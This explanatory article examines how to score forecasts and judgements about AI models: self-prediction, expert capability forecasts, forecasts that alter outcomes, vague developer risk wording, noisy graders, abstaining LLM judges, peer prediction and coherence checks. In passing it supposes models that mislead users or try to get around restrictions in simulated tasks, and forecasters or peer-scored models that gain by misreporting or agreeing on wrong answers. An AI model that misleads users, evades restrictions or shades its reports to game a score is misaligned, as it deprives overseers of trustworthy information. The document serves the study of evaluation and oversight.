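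Researchers disagree about whether a model has special access to its own future behaviour. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of another model that had the same information. After training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a competing explanation, that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them, and each model resembles itself most.

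A user who only needs a good forecast can compare scores without settling that dispute. In the results so far, models have not predicted their own behaviour better than outside forecasters have. When OLMo-3 read its own runs, its rank correlation for repeating an answer was at most 0.16, far below that of the forecaster Levy and colleagues had trained. In the experiment on fine-tuning, models that forecast their own changes did slightly worse than chance. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were also weaker than the outside forecasters, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general.

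### Expert forecasts of capability

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel to forecast the best score any AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

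FRI concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but the test is small and its problems change. According to a comment below the post, the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A 95% interval for that score runs from about 12% to 62%. According to the same comment, earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The set may also have been easier than later ones. FRI accepts that later scores could be lower, but says the question will still resolve at 33% or more. The question counts the best result on any set, so models get several chances at an easy one.

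One result above the median doesn't show poor calibration, since half of all outcomes should fall above a calibrated expert's median. FRI had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier tests. These underestimates strengthen the case for poor calibration, but they aren't independent, because the same advances in AI raise scores on many tests.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

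Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast that a model will misbehave may affect the outcome, because it may lead the developer to change the model. A proper score then no longer ensures honesty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money and make a run more likely. The table applies the Brier score to the formula in that example.

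| Published probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, would be accurate once published. But the system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run almost certain and therefore easy to predict.

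A higher forecast of a serious incident would usually lead an AI developer to make the incident less likely. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident if the forecast is 0%, and each 10 percentage points in the forecast prompts enough safety work to lower that chance by 5 points. The only accurate forecast is then 20%. But a forecaster scored by the Brier rule does best by reporting 27.5%, which lowers the actual chance to about 16%. The expected penalty is 0.149, compared with 0.16 for the accurate forecast. The exaggeration makes the model safer, but the developer can't treat the forecast as the actual chance of an incident.

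Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how much a forecast can influence the outcome, some proper score makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the questioner wants. But the stakes under such a score must vary enormously from one probability to another, which makes it impractical. No proper score can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

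A questioner can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast from the developer until it resolves, but then it can't serve as a warning, which is its main use. The questioner can instead ask what will happen if the developer releases the model unchanged, but that forecast resolves only if the developer does so. If alarming forecasts stop releases, the track record will consist mostly of reassuring ones, and nobody will learn whether the alarms were justified.

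### "Cannot rule out" and "low"

Developers often describe the most serious risks in words. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" a critical level of capability in an unreleased model. Anthropic has rated risks from its models as "low".

A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability is compatible with a probability of 1% or 90%, and it will be right whether or not the model later proves to have the capability. To make it scorable, the developer would have to say something like "with probability 0.4, these outside evaluators will find by 31 October that this version meets our published definition". The claim should also specify which tools and how much time the evaluators get, since a model that fails a short test may pass a longer one.

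The developer could instead state the probability threshold behind "cannot rule out". If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as the safeguards cost, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. The phrase would then mean "more than 2%". An outsider could learn little from one such statement, but could score a series of them as answers to a threshold test.

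"Low" is even vaguer, because it could describe the probability of harm, the amount of harm or some combination of the two. A scorable version would specify an incident, a period, a judge and a probability, for example "a probability below 1% that this model causes damage of more than $100 million within a year of release, as determined by a named panel".

Even that number would be hard to check, because a year without an incident is likely whether the true probability is 1% or 10%. If a developer gave 40 such ratings and the true probability were 10% each time, the chance of no incidents would be only 1.5%, provided the cases were independent. But few developers release 40 comparable models, and successive models from one company tend to share flaws, so the cases may not be independent.

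Part of the case for leaving judgements about unprecedented kinds of disaster in words is that nobody has a base rate for them, and readers may mistake an invented "0.7%" for a measurement. An honest expert might only be able to say that the probability is between 0.1% and 5%, and no score can fully reward the expert for reporting that range honestly. A developer also has a stake in the outcome, and can use a small number to reassure the public for years before anyone can show that it was wrong.

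If every reasonable estimate of the probability lies between 5% and 60%, and the safeguards are worthwhile above 2%, the developer should adopt them without waiting for agreement on a single figure.

These arguments are strongest for unprecedented disasters. They don't apply to events that testers can count, such as a model's attempts to get around a restriction in 100,000 simulated tasks. A developer can forecast the rates of such events and publish the results. It can describe the larger risk in words and state the threshold that would change its decision. Readers could then at least check the measurable claims behind the verbal judgement.

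## Judgements with no agreed correct answer

A forecast that a model will mislead users in 2% of its replies can be scored only after someone judges which replies were misleading. The judge is often another language model, which makes mistakes. Careful human readers may also disagree about borderline replies, which leaves no agreed correct answer to score the forecast against.

### Errors in the recorded outcomes

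Label noise means errors in the outcomes against which a scorer grades reports. Suppose a model misleads users in 2% of its replies, and a grader misjudges any reply with probability 0.05, whether or not it is misleading. The grader flags 95% of the misleading replies and 5% of the others, so the chance that it flags a randomly chosen reply is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068.

A proper score rewards the respondent for predicting whatever the scorer records. A respondent who believes the true probability is 0.02, and knows about the grader's errors, therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.068. In general, if the grader flags a share e₀ of the innocent replies and misses a share e₁ of the misleading ones, the best report for a true probability p is

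e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p.

The best report can never fall below e₀. With 5% errors, the best reports for failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are 0.0509 and 0.0501, so it is hard to tell a safe model from one that is ten times safer using the recorded outcomes. Noise also makes changes look smaller. If the true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged replies rises only from 6.8% to 8.6%.

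Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score so that respondents can go back to reporting what they believe. They adapted the correction from a method for training classifiers on mislabelled data. Let S₁ be the ordinary score of a report if the claim is true and S₀ its score if the claim is false. The surrogate score is

- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the grader records "true",
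- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the grader records "false".

If the claim is true, the grader records "true" with probability 1 − e₁ and "false" with probability e₁. Averaging the two lines with these weights cancels the S₀ terms and leaves exactly S₁. If the claim is false, the average is S₀ for the same reason. The surrogate score therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary score with perfect labels. The table applies this to the Brier penalty in the example.

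| Score | Report | Penalty if flagged | Penalty if not flagged | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.960 | 0.000 | 0.0657 |
| Ordinary | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.005 | 0.0634 |
| Surrogate | 0.02 | 1.014 | −0.053 | 0.0196 |
| Surrogate | 0.068 | 0.917 | −0.043 | 0.0219 |

The small bonus for unflagged replies makes up for the innocent replies that the grader flags by mistake.

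The correction makes scores more variable. In this example, a scorer needs about four times as many replies as she would with perfect labels to measure an average score with the same precision. With error rates of 40% in both directions, she would need about 300 times as many.

The scorer also has to know the error rates accurately. If she assumes 5% and the grader's true rate is 3%, the best report for a true probability of 0.02 becomes 0. If the true rate is 7%, it becomes 0.041. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives an idea of how well researchers usually know these rates. It compared its model graders with human labels on samples of 100 answers and found 90% to 97% agreement. Five errors in 100 checks are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. To estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the scorer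 would have to check about 1,800 innocent replies by hand. The correction also assumes that the grader's errors don't depend on anything the respondent can see. If the grader mostly errs on long replies, for example, a respondent can gain by misreporting on those.

Liu and Chen can also estimate the error rates without verified answers, from how often respondents agree. Suppose 30% of replies are misleading, and each human reader flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. One reader then flags 31% of the replies, two readers both flag 19.9%, and three readers all flag 15.43%. If the readers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and the scorer knows that misleading replies are a minority, only one set of error rates fits these three figures. She doesn't need to know the exact share, but if she didn't know it was below half, she couldn't rule out that every reader had swapped the two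 labels.

The equations only work if the readers are independent. Three copies of the same reader would flag the same 31% of replies, so all three figures would be 0.31 and the equations would give an error rate of zero.

Liu and Chen tried the method on seven sets of people's answers to questions about topics such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. For the skin lesions, people's error rates on the two possible answers were 29% and 43%, but the method estimated 13% and 29%. Across all seven sets, most of its 14 estimates were below the true rate and none was above it, as one would expect if people tend to make the same mistakes. The method did better on a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants, where it produced scores close to the true Brier scores without using any outcomes.

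### Judges that pass doubtful cases to people

A scorer can also reduce label noise by letting an automated judge abstain when it is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the judge's confidence cut-off so that its verdicts match people's at a chosen rate. Their judges decide which of two texts is better.

The researchers first collect human verdicts on a few hundred pairs. They start with a cut-off close to 1, at which the judge decides almost nothing, and lower it in steps. At each step they count the cases the judge decides and those where it disagrees with people, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. They stop before this limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate.

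Suppose the user tolerates 10% disagreement and wants 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher. At one cut-off, the judge decides 200 cases and disagrees with people on 12. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the researchers can try a lower cut-off. There, the judge decides 300 cases and disagrees on 25. The observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, which exceeds the user's tolerance, so they keep the previous cut-off. Even a judge that never disagreed would need at least 22 decided cases to meet the user's requirement.

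The guarantee is that for at least 90% of the samples of human verdicts the researchers might have drawn, the chosen cut-off gives at least 90% agreement on new cases from the same source. It holds for any reasonable measure of confidence, but a poor measure lowers coverage. When GPT-4-turbo stated its confidence, its calibration error on one set of chat replies was 0.215. Jung and colleagues lowered the error to 0.095 by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results.

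The researchers tested the method 1,000 times on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. Their full system runs a cheap model first and uses a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is low.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
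| GPT-4, cut-off set from the observed disagreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full system, cut-off set from the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show that the upper limit reduces coverage by two percentage points but raises how often the judge reaches its target from about half the time to nine times in ten. On ordinary chat replies, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time without abstaining. The full system reached a target of 85% agreement while deciding 63% of cases.

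*SCOPE* (2026) extends the idea by correcting for a judge's preference bias before setting the cut-off, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) does so by combining several judges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the idea to factual answers. Its judge first decides from memory whether an answer is right. If unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. The table gives the coverage of a 14-billion-parameter judge on a smaller model's answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and to questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

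| Tolerated error rate | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

Searching helped most on the harder questions. Without search, coverage at a tolerated error rate of 20% was 87% on TriviaQA and 35% on HotpotQA. The average error rate stayed at or below the tolerated rate in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. However, this judge is almost useless on HotpotQA for a user who can accept only 5% errors.

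In the main results, another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model's labels. If the model mislabels 5% of the accepted cases, the real error rate could be as high as 15% when the certified rate is 10%.

### What agreement with people leaves open

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that guarantees of agreement with people are not "absolute correctness certificates". When people disagree, it is also unclear whom an LLM judge agrees with. Jung and colleagues count a verdict as right if it matches the majority of the annotators. If people split 60 to 40 on pairs of replies, a judge that always sided with the majority would have perfect agreement by this measure, although a randomly chosen person would reject 40% of its verdicts. Small panels also add noise. If 60% of people prefer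 one reply, a panel of three will favour the other one 35% of the time.

Annotators often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the automated judge did worse where people agreed less. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that many items have several defensible ratings, depending on how a reader interprets the instructions. More careful annotators would not produce a single correct label for such items.

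Researchers often respond by comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of labels and people agreed with each other on 88.9%, which suggests that the judge is nearly as good as another annotator. But a judge can come close to the human average and still often differ from people on the items where they agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted what happens to a model's claim after a user disputes it into four categories. After allowing for chance, its judge's agreement with people was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and people's agreement with each other was 0.54. Yet on the items where both human annotators agreed, the judge gave their answer only 44.9% of the time. That rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the categories into two, based on whether the model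 kept or dropped its claim. The judge was therefore adequate for measuring how often a model backs down, but not for distinguishing the four categories.

A judge that abstains on disputed cases avoids some of these problems. In Jung and colleagues' data, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases the system decided, compared with 82% on those where it abstained. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models chose "hard to say" more often on legal questions that divided the annotators. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that how widely a judge spread its probability over the possible verdicts correlated only weakly with human disagreement, or not at all.

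Abstention also distorts any rate calculated from the decided cases. Suppose a judge decides 800 of 1,000 replies and finds 16 of them misleading, a rate of 2%. If 10% of the 200 undecided replies are misleading, the true rate is 3.6%. Scoring a forecast of the true rate requires having people judge at least a sample of the undecided replies.

When an item is disputed, a questioner can replace it with a question that a survey can resolve. For example, "Is this reply misleading?" may have no agreed answer, so the questioner can instead ask what share of 1,000 randomly chosen users would call the reply misleading. If 60% of them call it misleading, a respondent who reported 0.6 is exactly right.

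### Scoring respondents against one another

If a questioner can't obtain a trustworthy label, she can score each respondent against the others. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, a respondent reports what she saw. The questioner works out what this implies about another respondent's report and grades that forecast with a proper score.

In the earlier example, each reader flags 31% of replies, and two readers both flag 19.9%. A reader who finds a reply misleading should expect a second reader to flag it with probability 0.199/0.31 = 0.64. For a reader who finds it acceptable, the probability is 0.16. The questioner enters 0.64 or 0.16 as the reader's forecast, depending on whether the reader calls the reply misleading or acceptable. If the second reader is honest, a reader who found the reply misleading expects a Brier penalty of 0.23 for saying so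 and 0.46 for calling it acceptable.

A reader does best by reporting honestly only if the other readers are honest too. If all the readers call every reply acceptable without reading it, they always forecast a 0.16 chance that a peer will flag the reply. No peer ever does, so the penalty is 0.16² = 0.026, compared with an average of 0.164 for honest readers. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people settled on untruthful strategies more often than on honesty. The original method also requires the questioner to know in advance how closely the readers' impressions agree.

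Readers who are paid for agreeing with their peers have a reason to look for whatever those peers will notice, even if they don't coordinate. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, and an expert who knows that it is Maine may still say Florida to match them. In another example, students grading essays judge the quality of the reasoning correctly with probability 0.7 and the quality of the writing correctly with probability 0.9. Two students who both judge the reasoning agree 58% of the time, and two who only check the writing agree 82% of the time. A scheme that pays for agreement therefore pays more for the easier and less relevant check. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking respondents for both their own answer and the answer a less expert person would give.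 This assumes that experts know what less expert people believe.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can reward a minority that is right. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents receive a second score for the accuracy of their predictions. Suppose 30 of 100 people say Maine and predict that 20% will do so, while the other 70 say Florida and predict that 5% will say Maine.

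| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine | 0.30 | 0.076 | 1.38 | −0.03 | 1.35 |
| Florida | 0.70 | 0.902 | −0.25 | −0.32 | −0.58 |

Maine wins because it is more common than people expected. Someone who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than others expect, because her own view is evidence that people hold it. Her honest answer is therefore the one she should expect to be surprisingly common. This reasoning requires a large group of honest respondents who start from the same assumptions and update them consistently. In Liu and Chen's tests, the truth serum's scores generally did not rank people by their actual performance, though Liu and Chen acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair.

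Reciprocal scoring is intended for questions that will resolve too late to score forecasts, or never. Two groups of forecasters consider the same question separately, and each forecaster's score depends on how close she comes to the other group's median. If the other group is well informed and honest, the best way to predict its median is to think carefully about the question. But a forecaster who puts a risk at 10% and expects the other group's median to be 3% will score best by reporting 3%.

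In a self-resolving market, respondents report one after another and can see the earlier reports. The market closes at random, and the last report takes the place of the outcome. Suppose a respondent moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and the last report is 0.8. On the logarithmic score she earns

0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17.

If the last report had been 0.5, she would have lost 0.09. The idea is that a late respondent knows everything the earlier reports reveal and something more, so an honest report should bring the price closer to its final value. This fails if later respondents have nothing to add, or if the last one has no reason to be honest.

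### Language models that share their errors

All these methods need respondents whose errors are at least partly independent. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a common misconception leads every model to the wrong answer on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and each model independently gets 5% of the rest wrong. Each model is then wrong on 14.5% of the questions, but any two models agree on 91.5% of them. A scorer who assumed that all errors were independent would infer from this agreement that each model is wrong only 4.5% of the time. Adding more models wouldn't reveal the misconception. Checking 100 of one model's answers against an outside source probably would, since it should turn up 14 or 15 errors.

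Each method fails on the same questions, but in a different way. Under peer prediction, a model that knows the right answer loses points by giving it. Under reciprocal scoring, two panels of models that both estimate a 20% risk at 5% get perfect scores. In a self-resolving market, the first model to move the price from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.37 if later models share its view, whether or not the claim is true.

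The truth serum could reward a lone model that avoids the misconception, but only if its answer is more common than the models predict. If one model in ten says Maine and they all predict exactly that share, both answers score zero. If they expect two in ten to say Maine, that answer scores −0.69 and Florida scores 0.12. Models that resemble one another may also predict one another's answers well, so that few answers are much more common than predicted.

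*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It scores a model by how much its answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer, and reports that this method resists deception. However, the method can still reward an honest mistake that all three models share, because the shared mistake also helps predict the third model's answer.

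Agreement among models can also have good causes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models that read the same detailed definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators. The researchers examined 91 cases in which the models' majority label differed from the annotators' and found systematic human errors, such as filing a conversation under one category when several applied. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people, so agreement among models is some evidence of how clear a case is. How far a scorer can rely on it depends on how often the models are wrong together, which she can measure only on questions with known answers.

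### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Coherence checks work without known outcomes or peers' judgements. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one, as must the probabilities of any set of answers when exactly one is right. Someone who gives 0.7 to "the evidence supports this claim" and 0.6 to "the evidence does not support this claim" should be willing to pay $1.30 for two bets, one on each statement, that together return exactly $1.

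These reports also score worse than they need to, whether or not the evidence supports the claim. Their Brier penalties add up to 0.45 if it does and 0.65 if it doesn't. Lowering both reports by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, reduces those totals to 0.405 and 0.605.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran such checks on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels. For example, one sentence could imply another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the researchers asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its next word would be "yes" and from the number it stated.

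| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen, next word | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |

A program that applied a threshold of 0.5 to Qwen's next-word probabilities would have rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. The two methods of obtaining probabilities from the same model erred in opposite directions, so the result depends partly on the method. Jev did better on negation, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. Some of these gaps may come from a general sensitivity to wording, since Jev's answers to two phrasings of the same question differed by 0.06.

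A failed check proves that something is wrong. If a claim and its negation get 0.7 and 0.6, at least one of the two reports is off by 0.15 or more, whatever the true probability is. Passing proves much less, because a respondent that gives one-third to each of three labels on every item passes every check even though its answers carry no information about the items. Most of Qwen's stated numbers were 0.95 or 0.05, which sum to one whether or not they fit the evidence. Jev's top label matched the reference label on only 63.8% of items. In Paleka and colleagues' election example, a forecaster who stakes everything on one result can be perfectly coherent and still wrong.
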